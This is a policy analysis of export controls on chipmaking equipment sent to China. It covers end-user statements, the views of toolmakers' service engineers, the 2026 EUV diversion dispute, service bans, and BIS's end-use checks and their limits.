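The requirement applies when the licensable goods in an order are worth more than $50,000 in total, which covers practically any complete chipmaking machine. Computers need a statement at any value, and certain cameras need one above $5,000. Exporters may not split an order to stay under the limit. A statement can cover several orders. It has no fixed expiry date and remains valid until the exporter has shipped the listed quantities. BIS adopted that validity rule in 2015 after exporters complained that MOFCOM was reluctant to issue a new statement while goods listed on the old one remained unshipped.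 If a fab takes delivery over three years, the last machine can therefore arrive under a three-year-old description of the fab's plans.

Software and technology are exempt, as are goods sent temporarily for demonstration or testing. For replacement parts worth up to $75,000, the exporter can use the buyer's own statement instead.

Whether an exporter needs a MOFCOM statement also depends on why the goods need a licence. Apart from computers and cameras, section 748.10 covers goods that need a licence for China "for any reason on the Commerce Control List". A general 3B991 machine going to SMIC needs a licence because of the Entity List, so on a plain reading the exporter needs no statement, although BIS can demand one in any individual case. A 3B991 machine shipped to an unlisted fab without a licence would have no statement either. Much of the general equipment that a fab can lawfully resell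 therefore has no statement.

Validated end users, such as Samsung's fab in Xi'an, were also exempt. The fab now depends on an annual licence, so the requirement should apply again unless BIS has waived it.

BIS keeps the statement largely because it is linked to inspections. In April 2004 the two governments reached an understanding on US officials' visits to Chinese end users. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) attributes the requirement to China's decision that officials need a statement before they can make a check. In 2007 BIS extended the requirement to goods controlled for reasons other than national security, so that it could visit a wider range of buyers. At the same time, it raised the general threshold from $5,000 to $50,000 to keep the total near the existing 500 to 600 statements a year.

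### What the Netherlands and Japan ask for

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan appears to require a Chinese government document for a chipmaking machine. The Dutch foreign ministry told NOS that, for an individual licence, officials must know the product, its value, the end user and the end use in advance. The exporter supplies these details, and any declaration of end use comes from the buyer.

Japan also deals with the buyer directly, through METI's *End-Use Certificate*, which the end user completes and the exporter presents to the ministry. In a METI worked example, the user promises that it alone will use the item, that the item will stay in the country, and that it will be used for civil purposes. In another METI version of the form, the signatory can either promise to seek the exporter's consent before reselling the item or name the one customer who will buy it and state how that customer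 will use it.

A Japanese certificate thus contains more promises than the MOFCOM statement, and they come from the company that controls the machine. The certificate gives Japanese officials no comparable link to inspections, but a Chinese-language notice published by CISTEC warns buyers that METI may ask, directly or through the exporter, how they are using and storing an item. The notice asks buyers to cooperate as far as possible.

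### A false buyer at the time of sale

Paperwork is most useful against a buyer who is lying from the start. Suppose a new company orders an etching machine for a 40 nm fab in Wuxi but is really buying it for YMTC in Wuhan. Someone has to name a false end user in writing before the machine can leave the United States. A small trading company that hopes to stay in business might decide the lie is not worth the risk.

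The supplier can also check the document. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests comparing a buyer's end-user statement with the licence, purchase order, invoice, carrier's tracking data and warehouse receipts. The paper is about AI chips, but the same comparison would work for chipmaking machines, which are far fewer and much harder to move discreetly. A tracking record that ended in Wuhan would quickly expose this buyer.

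Still, Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low. Companies can forge papers or hide their owners, so they expect the checks to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. A company backed by a large chipmaker does not need to forge papers. It can build a real cleanroom in Wuxi, take delivery there and move the machine six months later. A delivery verification would not reveal the move, because the machine did arrive in China.

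If investigators uncover a diversion scheme, the end-user statement is good evidence. It names an end user and carries a date and a signature, so an internal purchasing plan from before that date could show that the declaration was false when the importer made it. If only an import company signed, it is harder to prove that the fab was behind the scheme. The ministry's seal does not relieve the supplier of its duty under US rules to disclose anything it knows about the real user or use, even if this contradicts the statement.

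### An honest buyer who resells after three years

Suppose instead that the Wuxi fab is genuine. It runs the machine for three years, then sells it to a company with a 14 nm line. The MOFCOM statement was true when the importer signed it and did not have to include a promise about resale, so the sale does not make it false. The fab still needs a US licence to transfer a 3B001 machine, whether or not it signed anything.

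The statement helps with tracing because it records who the first owner was supposed to be. An investigator who finds the machine in the 14 nm fab can match its serial number to the toolmaker's shipping records. But no one has to update the statement when the machine changes hands. The toolmaker must tell BIS if it learns that the facts in the statement have changed. A separate rule requires it to report any material change in the transaction that it learns of while the licence is valid, generally four years, even after it has shipped everything.

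An owner that follows the law would create a new record when it transfers a machine. Since 2015 BIS has applied the same document rules to licence applications for in-country transfers and for exports, so a fab with a transfer licence would have to obtain any required MOFCOM statement before handing over the machine. The form is awkward for a transfer because it has a field for the importer, and neither Chinese company is importing anything. A seller who expects a refusal is unlikely to apply.

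A COCOM-style import certificate would add almost nothing to controls on moving chipmaking equipment inside China. These certificates mainly covered goods leaving the importing country, and a machine moved between Chinese fabs stays in China. The importer also promised not to divert the goods without its own government's permission, which a Chinese fab could probably get.

The Japanese certificate is better suited to this case. If the buyer promised that it alone would use the machine, a resale outside METI's transfer procedure breaks that promise. If METI asked about the machine three years later, the old owner would also have to admit the sale, evade the question or lie. But METI asks only when it thinks an inquiry is necessary, so it may never ask about a resale that nobody suspects. Routine annual questions would be more useful.

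### An honest buyer whose production changes

The documents are weakest when the owner keeps the machine and starts making different chips. If the owner described the end use vaguely, the new production may not contradict the statement. For example, the promise of civil use that Japan asks for does not rule out advanced phone chips. If the statement specifies "28 nm chips for cars", the new production plainly does not match it, but the owner can say its plans changed after it bought the machine. To show that the statement was false when signed, an investigator would need evidence of what the owner intended that day.

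The buyer's statement under US rules comes closest to covering this case. eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires the buyer to promptly send the exporter a new statement if the facts or its intentions change. The signer must have personal knowledge of the statement's contents and authority over how the company uses the goods, and cannot delegate the signature to an agent. For China, though, this statement replaces the MOFCOM one only for replacement parts worth up to $75,000.

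Those parts may matter more than their price suggests, because a fab buys its etching machine once but needs parts for as long as the machine runs. A supplier that needs licences for the parts will therefore have to ask for statements again. If the fab has switched to 14 nm and signs a new statement that it needs a part for 28 nm production, it has lied about what it is doing now and can't claim that its plans changed later. But one signed statement can support licence applications for up to four years, so a fab might sign just before the switch and then merely fail to send an update.

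BIS could close some of this gap without new legislation, because it can already demand a buyer's statement for any application or make one a condition of a licence. It could ask for the machine's serial number, the building where it is installed and the most advanced process running there, and require the fab to confirm these details every year. This would cost little. A determined fab could still lie, but it could no longer use a vague or outdated description as an excuse.

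### When the certifying government wants the chips

The main objection to the MOFCOM statement is that the ministry belongs to a government that wants the restricted chips made. Many of the buyers are state-owned, so the ministry often certifies a purchase by another part of the same state. It has little reason to question a fab's account of its plans, and even less to punish a fab that later uses its machines to make 7 nm chips for Huawei. COCOM's certificates relied on an importing government that shared the exporting government's aim, but here the two governments' aims conflict.

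BIS regulations make the ministry's end-user statement only one factor in a licensing decision, and BIS will not consider recommendations from the government that issued the statement.

A recorded promise can be useful even if the certifying government never enforces it, because it gives the exporting government grounds to refuse the buyer's next licence. In the notice published by CISTEC, METI warns that false statements, concealment or broken commitments may count against later licence applications. Such a record should also help in the Netherlands, where officials judge each application on its merits, because a broken declaration is a reason to refuse that particular buyer. It is not known how often Dutch officials refuse licences for this reason. The Dutch foreign ministry told NOS that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan in the five years to October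 2025, but it does not comment on refusals.

The argument is weaker for the United States. BIS already presumes that it will refuse supplies for advanced production by Chinese companies, so it has little need to cite a broken promise when rejecting SMIC's next application. The prescribed MOFCOM statement also contains no promise about resale. A false declaration would matter more for an unlisted mature-node fab with a clean record, whose application BIS might otherwise approve.

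In all three countries, refusing the next licence works only against a buyer that needs another one and applies under the same name. A refusal would do Hua Hong considerable harm, but it would not hurt a company set up to make one purchase for somebody else.

The better reason for BIS to keep requiring the MOFCOM statement is that China treats it as a precondition for a visit to check on the buyer. A buyer that blocks such a visit risks closer scrutiny of later applications or a place on the Unverified List or the Entity List, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. But the requirement also lets MOFCOM hold up a sale that Washington has already approved. American exporters were complaining about the ministry's delays and lack of transparency in 2007, and they still cannot ship until they have its statement.

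## What the makers' on-site staff can see, and what withdrawing them does

The maker's engineers return to a machine for as long as it works, while the buyer may sign an end-user statement only once. The engineers are often the only people inside a Chinese fab who report to a company abroad. They also keep the machine running, so a government that orders them out of a restricted fab hurts the fab but loses a possible source of information about it.

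### Staff and service revenue

ASML had fewer than 500 employees on the Chinese mainland in 2017 and more than 1,500 by August 2022, according to the South China Morning Post. TMTPost (2023) counted over 1,600 in 2023, along with 12 warehousing and logistics centres, a training centre and a repair centre. That was slightly more than one employee for each of the 1,400 machines ASML then had in the country, though not all of them worked in service. American controls have not reversed the growth. Liu (2026) reported in *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* that the company planned to recruit about 300 more people there in 2026, including installation and customer service engineers.

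Most of the engineers who visit Chinese fabs are Chinese. According to ChinaTalk's mid-2026 analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire engineers locally and send specialists from abroad only for certain jobs. Toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies.

ASML's accounts combine repairs and upgrades under "installed base management" (ASML 2026). heise online's *Lithography systems* puts these sales at €8.2 billion worldwide for 2025, a quarter of the company's revenue. China provided 33% of ASML's total sales that year, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). If service and upgrades followed the same split, Chinese customers paid about €2.7 billion for them. The real figure is probably lower, because China has none of the EUV machines that need the most attention.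 ChinaTalk writes that servicing machines in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income, but at ASML that is the share from service and upgrades in all countries.

### What each job reveals

Installation gives the maker its best evidence of where a machine is. ASML's *Field Service Engineer*, an advert for a job in Chengdu, lists unloading the components, inspecting them for damage, assembling them, then aligning and testing the machine. The engineers doing this see the building, the serial number and some of the equipment nearby. But the fab has not made anything on the machine yet, so the engineers know only what the customer tells them about its use.

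Staff who calibrate the machines and support the production process learn more about how the machines are used. ASML's *Customer support* describes applications specialists who gather information with customers and tune the machines to their production requirements. That requires knowing how fine the lines are and how accurately one layer must sit on another. A fab that prints 7 nm chips by repeated patterning needs tighter alignment than one that makes 28 nm chips in single exposures, so an experienced engineer would probably notice the difference. The fab could hide its advanced process by leaving it to its own staff and asking for help only with the older one.

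Preventive maintenance happens more often but reveals less. ASML and Tokyo Electron station staff at fabs full-time to calibrate machines and swap parts before they fail, according to ChinaTalk. These engineers can confirm that a machine is still in place and see how heavily the fab uses it. A worn light source shows that a scanner has exposed many wafers, but not what was on them.

A request for a part normally includes the machine's identity and a delivery address. ASML fills more than 99% of requests within 24 hours because it keeps stock near its customers, so many parts have already crossed the border when a Chinese fab asks for them. ASML also plans a reuse and repair centre in Beijing, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing*. A module that breaks in Wuxi could go to Beijing for repair and return to the same scanner without passing through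 Dutch customs. ASML would still have a record of the repair, but authorities that rely on licensing at the border would see less of it.

The maker learns little about a machine's location from supplying software and upgrades. It does learn what the machine can do, because engineers have to know its version and settings before changing them. A customer that buys an upgrade for better alignment may be preparing a finer process or may just want fewer defective 28 nm chips.

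Remote diagnostics can fill the gaps between visits. ASML uses diagnostic tools to predict failures and monitoring software to find machines that are producing less than they should. This data can show a sudden stop, a long period offline or a change in workload. How much it shows about the chips being made depends on how much the customer shares, and chipmakers guard their process recipes closely.

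| Work | Where the machine is | How it is set up | What the fab makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Engineers see the building and serial number | Complete record on that day | Only the customer's stated plan |
| Calibration and process support | Engineers confirm it if they work on site | Detailed settings | The best clues: line width and alignment accuracy |
| Preventive maintenance | Engineers confirm it at each visit | Wear and altered parts | How heavily the fab uses the machine |
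| Parts | A delivery address, possibly a warehouse | Which module failed | Little, unless orders exceed normal wear |
| Software and upgrades | Little | Version and performance | A request for more accuracy may be a clue |
| Remote diagnostics | A connection that the owner may be able to cut | Faults, speed and accuracy | Changes in workload |

### The EUV dispute of June 2026

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senior ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. Bloomberg first reported the exchange, citing unnamed sources, and *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarises it. ASML answered that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. It also argued that nobody could secretly move or run such a machine. An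 EUV scanner is about the size of a school bus, weighs some 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds few of them.

An internal ASML presentation listed 314 EUV systems in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, none of them in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The working machines communicate with ASML continuously, so the company can detect an interruption or unusual activity. Customers also need ASML's direct help to dismantle a machine and install it elsewhere. SMIC once bought an EUV scanner, but the machine has never left the Netherlands.

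The US government published no evidence, and the Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about whether it had any proof. Anonymous officials made the narrower allegation that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, including systems for transporting the machines, but declined to show evidence for that either. Liu (2026) reported in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some people in the industry ridiculed the whole idea.

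ASML's argument is persuasive for the 314 working machines. A diverted scanner would be missing from some chipmaker's production line as well as from ASML's data, and the chipmaker would have to keep quiet about it. The argument is weaker for the 26 retired machines, which presumably no longer send data. For those, ASML depends on its records of who took them and what happened to the parts. Rebuilding one without ASML would be extremely difficult, but a Chinese laboratory could learn from individual modules.

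ASML's denial also does not fully rule out the narrower allegation. A frame for lifting or transporting an EUV scanner is arguably not equipment for use "in" the scanner, so ASML could have exported one without contradicting its statement. Exporting a frame would be very different from exporting an EUV machine. ASML has an obvious interest in being believed, but the US government could have released a photograph, an address or a serial number and released nothing. A working ASML EUV scanner in China is therefore very unlikely.

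### How much carries over to older scanners

ASML's argument starts from the fact that no EUV machine should be in China. DUV scanners, however, have entered China lawfully for decades, so one in Shanghai is suspicious only if it belongs in a different building or its owner is using it for a forbidden process. Either is much harder for an outsider to notice than the presence of an EUV machine.

| ASML's point about EUV | DUV immersion scanners in China | Older and simpler machines |
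|---|---|---|
| None should be in China | Many are there lawfully | Many are there lawfully |
| ASML has built few | ASML shipped 131 in 2025 alone | Thousands are in use worldwide |
| Too big to move unnoticed | A move within China crosses no border | Often easier to move |
| Needs constant service | Needs frequent service, mostly from local engineers | The owner or an independent firm can do much of it |
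| Communicates with ASML continuously | Remote monitoring exists, but the owner may be able to cut it off | May have no connection |

Moving a DUV scanner is a routine commercial job. ASML sells a relocation service that includes planning, engineers and the rental of special tools, and it can refurbish or upgrade the machine during the move. A fab with nothing to hide has good reason to use the service, because installing a scanner badly is an expensive mistake. ASML therefore probably knows about most relocations of its recent machines. The owner of a diverted scanner would try to manage without ASML's help, perhaps by using former ASML engineers.

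Resale is also common. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* says that about 95% of the systems the company sold in the previous 30 years are still in use, and that many customers sell machines they no longer need. To estimate that percentage, ASML must know roughly what has happened to its old machines, but it may not know exactly where each one is. It has not published a count for DUV machines like the one it prepared for EUV.

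In the earlier example, an NXT:1980i is resold to a company with a 7 nm line. If the buyer already has ASML engineers in the building, they will notice an extra scanner. The buyer could keep them out of that room, but then it would have to maintain the machine without them. If the first fab instead keeps the scanner and starts making 7 nm chips on it, the machine's location won't reveal the change to ASML. Only someone who works on the process, or who looks closely at the alignment data, is likely to notice.

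Toolmakers know still less about simpler machines. The PAS 5500, a lithography system that ASML introduced in the early 1990s, mostly makes chips for products such as cars and consumer electronics. An owner with good technicians could run one for long periods without a visit from ASML. The same is true of many older etching and deposition machines. Each matters less than an immersion scanner, but a 7 nm line needs many of the etching and deposition machines that are also used in older processes. Toolmakers are most likely to lose track of these machines.

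### Engineers as witnesses

A service engineer enters a fab at the customer's request and usually sees one machine and the route to it. An inspector would want to choose the day and the room, copy production records and talk to the operators. In a fab where a wafer bridge links the buildings, an engineer might spend a week repairing a scanner in the older building and never learn where its wafers went next.

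Confidentiality limits what engineers can pass on. Toolmakers serve rival chipmakers, and a chipmaker will not discuss its process with a supplier that might repeat the details. Contracts between toolmakers and chipmakers are private, so outsiders cannot tell what rules apply when a government asks for information. If ASML were known for passing on what its engineers saw in Shanghai, customers in Taiwan and South Korea might become more guarded too.

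ASML also has a financial reason to stay quiet. China is a large market, and a customer there might give its next order to someone else if it learned that ASML had reported it. ASML has said that national security judgments are for governments, not suppliers. But it requires employees to follow policies meant to prevent unauthorised transactions, so an engineer who finds an unexpected serial number should raise it inside the company, though it is less clear what the company does next.

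A Chinese engineer in Wuhan who told American officials about a YMTC production line could go to prison. China's Data Security Law forbids people and organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. Its counter-espionage law, which the government broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. Sending the same information to headquarters in an ordinary service report is safer, but probably still carries some risk if the engineer knows that a foreign government will read it.

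Subcontractors and independent repair firms may never tell the toolmaker some of what they know. A toolmaker can require its own subcontractors to record serial numbers and addresses, but it can't require this of a local firm that the fab hires directly. A fab with a diverted machine would therefore prefer to hire a local firm.

Toolmakers also have no general legal duty to report what their engineers see. BIS's rule on service by Americans requires licences but not reports. A toolmaker must report material changes in a licensed transaction, but its other obligations depend on the conditions of its licence. BIS does not normally publish these conditions, so the number of licences that require reports on a machine's location or use is not publicly known. The Dutch duty to report signs of a link to weapons of mass destruction does not cover a scanner making 7 nm phone chips.

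American law may even discourage engineers from asking questions. A company that has to stop servicing a machine under General Prohibition Ten loses the customer's business. It does not have to tell BIS why it stopped, and it gains nothing by doing so. Deliberate ignorance is no defence, but it is hard to prove against an engineer who came only to fix a pump.

Hua Hong's Fab 6 suggests how little of what suppliers' engineers learn on site becomes public. Foreign suppliers' engineers may well have been working there while Huali prepared its 7 nm process, but the public learned of it from Reuters' unnamed sources. A toolmaker may have told BIS privately before then. If not, either the engineers didn't notice the new process, or they did and neither they nor their employers told BIS.

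### The American ban on service

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first China-wide chip controls on 7 October 2022. The restrictions on "US persons" took effect five days later, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). US persons are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The restrictions covered their work on items outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), such as many Dutch and Japanese machines. ArentFox Schiff's *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022) lists servicing among the activities that needed a licence if the person knew the item was for a fab making advanced chips.

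The legal basis is unusual. BIS already restricted US persons' support for weapons of mass destruction, and it could notify them that a particular activity might amount to such support. In 2022 it notified all US persons at once that helping advanced chipmaking in China might do so.

According to press reports at the time, Lam Research and KLA immediately paused support for machines already installed at YMTC, halted new installations and withdrew their on-site staff. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. Companies had five days to read a complicated regulation, so they had good reason to withdraw before looking for exemptions.

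BIS amended the rule in October 2023, and it is now much narrower for individuals. The August 2026 text of eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* exempts people who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in one of two groups of friendly countries, which include the Netherlands and Japan, unless a Chinese company holds a majority. An American engineer employed by ASML can therefore service a scanner on SMIC's 7 nm line without a licence under this rule, but would need one to do the same job as an employee of SMIC. A freelancer who works for both companies is exempt only while working for ASML.

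The exemption is for individuals. An American toolmaker is itself a US person, so it still needs a licence to service its machines at an advanced fab in China if those machines fall outside the EAR, as some built abroad may. If the machines or spare parts are American-made, the end-use rule in section 744.23 restricts the parts, software and technical data the engineers would bring. BIS applies a presumption of denial to most applications. Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials therefore cannot normally support advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can.

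At mature fabs, however, US persons may service even the most restricted machines. The rule bars them from supplying certain sensitive equipment to China for any use, including types of etching and deposition machines, but allows them to service it at a fab with no advanced production. A company that does not know whether a fab makes advanced chips may still need a licence, and eCFR lists public information, market data and end-use statements among the things it should check. An American toolmaker therefore has a reason to ask what a fab makes before sending an engineer, but the rule does not require it to tell BIS the answer.

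### The Dutch limits that did not end service

The US government then tried to persuade its allies to withdraw too. In April 2024 it was reportedly pressing the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold to Chinese customers before the Dutch controls took effect (Lim, 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*). By August the Dutch government seemed ready to agree, at least in part. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that it would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion scanners in China and supply them with spare parts when the licences expired at the end of the year (Van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). Washington had reportedly threatened to use the foreign direct product rule to stop the work if the Netherlands and Japan did not act.

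No general withdrawal followed. In mid-2026 ChinaTalk reported that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service machines in fabs known to make advanced chips, and ASML was recruiting more service engineers. The Dutch government does not comment on refusals, so it may have refused some licence renewals without this becoming public. It already requires licences for specially designed parts, so it could restrict supplies to a particular fab without announcing a new policy.

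Dutch ministers now resist American pressure more openly. In November 2026, trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, a US bill that would push allies to end service at restricted fabs (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

### How long machines run without their maker

Some experts think the foreign machines in advanced Chinese fabs would be inoperable within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped servicing them. ChinaTalk reports this estimate without naming the experts or explaining their calculation, and doubts that the fabs would come to a halt. A year seems too short for SMIC, though it is possible for a fab with few spare parts and little experience.

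If ASML left China, most of the people who maintain its machines there would remain. Its local engineers could take jobs with the fabs or with Chinese repair firms, probably for more money. The fabs' own staff also know a good deal, because ASML trains them to troubleshoot and maintain the machines, and the engineer in the Chengdu job would teach them routine maintenance. But the fabs would lose the specialists who fly in for the hardest repairs, as well as access to ASML's designers and its data on thousands of other machines.

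Parts are a harder problem. A DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which is filled with gas and wears out with use. The main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a Chinese replacement. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of some machine parts, sometimes made from leaked designs. A fab might get a copied seal or circuit board from them, but it could not easily replace a damaged lens that way.

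Chinese fabs have had every reason to stockpile parts since 2022, but there is no public count of what they hold. How long a stock of one part lasts is easy to calculate:

T = S / (N × r)

Here S is the number of spares, N the number of machines and r the number of replacements each machine needs per year. To use invented figures, a fab with 40 spare laser modules for 20 scanners, each using one module a year, has enough for two years. If local technicians can restore half of the worn modules, the stock lasts four years. But a scanner stops when any essential part runs out, so the part with the shortest T sets the limit.

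A large fab can get round this by stripping some machines to repair others. SMIC's 7 nm output in late 2024 probably needed only 10 to 30 of its more than a hundred DUV machines, so the company could strip several for each one it kept running on the advanced line, as long as the models shared parts. This would reduce its production at older nodes. If the Chinese government decided that AI chips mattered more than car chips, SMIC could keep its 7 nm line running long after its total number of working DUV machines had begun to fall.

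Machines can also perform worse without stopping. A scanner that loses some alignment accuracy may still print good 28 nm chips but fail at 7 nm, where repeated patterning leaves less room for error. Withdrawing staff should therefore hurt advanced production first, through lower yields and longer stoppages. ASML says a stopped machine costs thousands of euros per minute. Even at €1,000 a minute, an extra week's wait for a repair would cost the scanner's owner about €10 million.

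Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 systems are still in use after three decades. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign electronics that are no longer made, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own machines, because suppliers had dropped old products and experienced engineers had retired. Chinese engineers would face a similar task on newer and more complicated scanners, without ASML's drawings or suppliers.

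Losing American engineers is evidently not enough to close a large Chinese fab. YMTC lost American support in 2022 and was still China's leading maker of NAND in 2026. SMIC's advanced lines also lost access to American toolmakers, but the company as a whole was running close to full capacity in mid-2026. However, neither company lost support from ASML or Tokyo Electron, and YMTC may have kept getting American equipment through other buyers. Both could also use Chinese etching and deposition machines, which are close to the best foreign ones. No large Chinese fab has yet had to run its scanners for years without the maker's support.

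China has the fewest alternatives to foreign equipment in lithography. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Reuters, July 2026) that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, is leading an effort to mass-produce immersion scanners. China reportedly planned to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. In theory, those 25 machines would be enough for an advanced line the size of SMIC's in 2024. But ASML spent two decades improving the speed and yield of its scanners, and the first Chinese models will probably produce fewer good wafers per machine.

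### Pulling engineers out or leaving them in

The case for withdrawal is that service directly supports production. A country that refuses to sell a fab a new scanner but keeps the old ones running has stopped only part of its help. Withdrawal also affects machines that arrived before any licence requirement, which export rules can no longer bring back. American toolmakers also have a fair complaint that they gave up this business while their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept it.

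However, a withdrawal is hard to repeat or reverse. Once the engineers have gone to work for the fab, the customer has less need for ASML to return and less to fear from another departure. A withdrawal would also give Chinese chipmakers more reason to buy domestic scanners. Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Centre, a Dutch research institute, told Sterling that Chinese companies already doubt they can rely on Dutch technology in the long run. A fab that expects to lose service may accept a worse Chinese machine, and its orders would pay for the next model.

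If the engineers leave, their employer also stops learning which serial numbers are on the factory floor, how worn the machines are and when the factory asks for tighter alignment. This loss matters less than it might seem, because governments have no regular way to obtain what the engineers know. It would matter more if licences required toolmakers to report what their engineers learn.

Whether withdrawing staff makes sense depends on the fab. The US and Dutch governments already know that SMIC South makes 7 nm chips. An ASML engineer there might learn something about yields or output, but that information matters less than the engineer's help in keeping the line running, so the case for withdrawal is strong. The case is weak at a mature fab, where production is lawful and the governments mainly need to know whether it has begun to change. Resident engineers are better placed to notice such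 a change than anyone else outside the company.

If toolmakers withdrew staff only from advanced fabs, those fabs would try to get parts and repairs through mature ones. But the toolmakers' staff would still be at the mature fabs and could compare each fab's orders with its machines. If a fab with ten scanners started using lasers at the rate of twenty, its supplier would have good reason to ask whether the extra lasers were going to scanners elsewhere.

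## How governments check machines in China and punish violations

Toolmakers' engineers may notice a machine in the wrong building, but they rarely have to tell a government. The United States also sends its own officials to look, on visits that BIS calls end-use checks. A pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer is genuine before the goods ship. Only a post-shipment verification can uncover a machine that has moved, because it checks whether the goods are where they should be and whether the owner is using them as declared.

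### From shipping record to factory visit

BIS needs MOFCOM's cooperation to arrange a visit to a Chinese fab, even after the ministry has issued its end-user statement. The Commerce Department complained for years about poor Chinese cooperation before it reached the April 2004 understanding with MOFCOM on visits, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, describes the American side of the process in its May audit of how BIS enforces controls on Russia and Belarus. A BIS analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a risky shipment and proposes a check, which a supervisor approves. The analyst tells the foreign government or the company that a check is coming and asks the exporter for the licence, the invoice and, if possible,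 photographs of the goods. An export control officer then agrees a date through the US embassy, makes the visit, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

- "Favorable" means that the owner is complying with the licence and the rules.
- "Unfavorable" means that there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use.
- "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or nobody could find it.

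BIS has not published an average time for arranging a visit in China. Its policy since October 2022 allows 60 days from the request. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, lawmakers asked David Peters, BIS's head of export enforcement, about delays. Peters said he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for long periods, but agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable, according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026).

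Even 60 days' notice gives a fab time to prepare, though how much this helps depends on what it has to hide. Suppose the mature-node fab in Wuxi has sold its American etching machine to a 14 nm fab. The Wuxi fab would have to get the machine back, reconnect it and hope that the officer did not compare serial numbers. If it still has the machine but now uses it for 14 nm chips, it only needs to run 28 nm wafers on the day of the visit. To discover the change, an officer would need process records and the training to read them. BIS has recognised the need for expertise, and its June 2025 budget request included $6 million for specialised engineers and technical experts, Axios (2025) reported.

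The way BIS chooses checks also makes it harder to detect resales of machines that have been in China for years. Each check concerns a particular export, and a resale between two Chinese fabs creates no export record. BIS could still find the machine missing if it checked the original shipment, but analysts tend to look at recent ones. Of those who selected checks related to Russia and Belarus, one searched transactions that were 12 months old and another went back as far as five years. If analysts working on China do the same, BIS is unlikely to visit a fab about a machine it sold more than five years after the machine was exported.

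### Eleven officers and 174 checks

A member of Congress said at the hearing that BIS still had only 11 export control officers overseas in February 2026. Some work at the embassy in Beijing. The officers carry out most of BIS's checks, and agents based in the United States travel to countries the officers don't cover. Worldwide, BIS's case system recorded 2,988 end-use checks in the two fiscal years to September 2023, about 1,500 a year.

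China's share is small. In a June audit of BIS's enforcement for China, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) counted the post-shipment verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong combined. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| US fiscal year (October to September) | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Exports per verification |
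|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its authority or, like farm goods, pose little risk. The ratios do make coverage look worse than it is. A better measure would be the share of controlled chipmaking machines that officers have visited, but BIS does not publish that figure.

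BIS also failed to follow up some of the checks it had approved. When the inspector general's staff reviewed the 642 verifications in the table, 99 were still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million in total. BIS redacted the descriptions of the goods, but the average of about $76,000 per check suggests that few were complete modern machines. The other 76 had stayed open beyond BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Analysts are supposed to submit a bad result to their supervisor within five days. They had not done so for 13 checks, so the Chinese parties had not been added to BIS's internal watch list, which flags companies for closer scrutiny when they next seek a licence.

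BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to open each file to see whether it is overdue. BIS accepted the recommendations for closer supervision but disputed the overall finding that its enforcement for China was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of that work.

More officers would help, but even a much larger staff could visit a Chinese fab only if the Chinese government let them in. A Senate subcommittee report blamed successful Chinese evasion partly on a shortage of China specialists and Chinese speakers in export enforcement, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 BIS asked for enough money to raise the number of overseas officers from 12 to 30. Congress has since provided some extra funding, and for fiscal 2027 BIS wants to add 40 officers abroad, Mondaq reports.

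### The Unverified List

A BIS official said that China allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022 (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*, 2024). So BIS presumably either carried out the verifications in the table for fiscal 2021 and 2022 in Hong Kong, or approved them but could not complete them.

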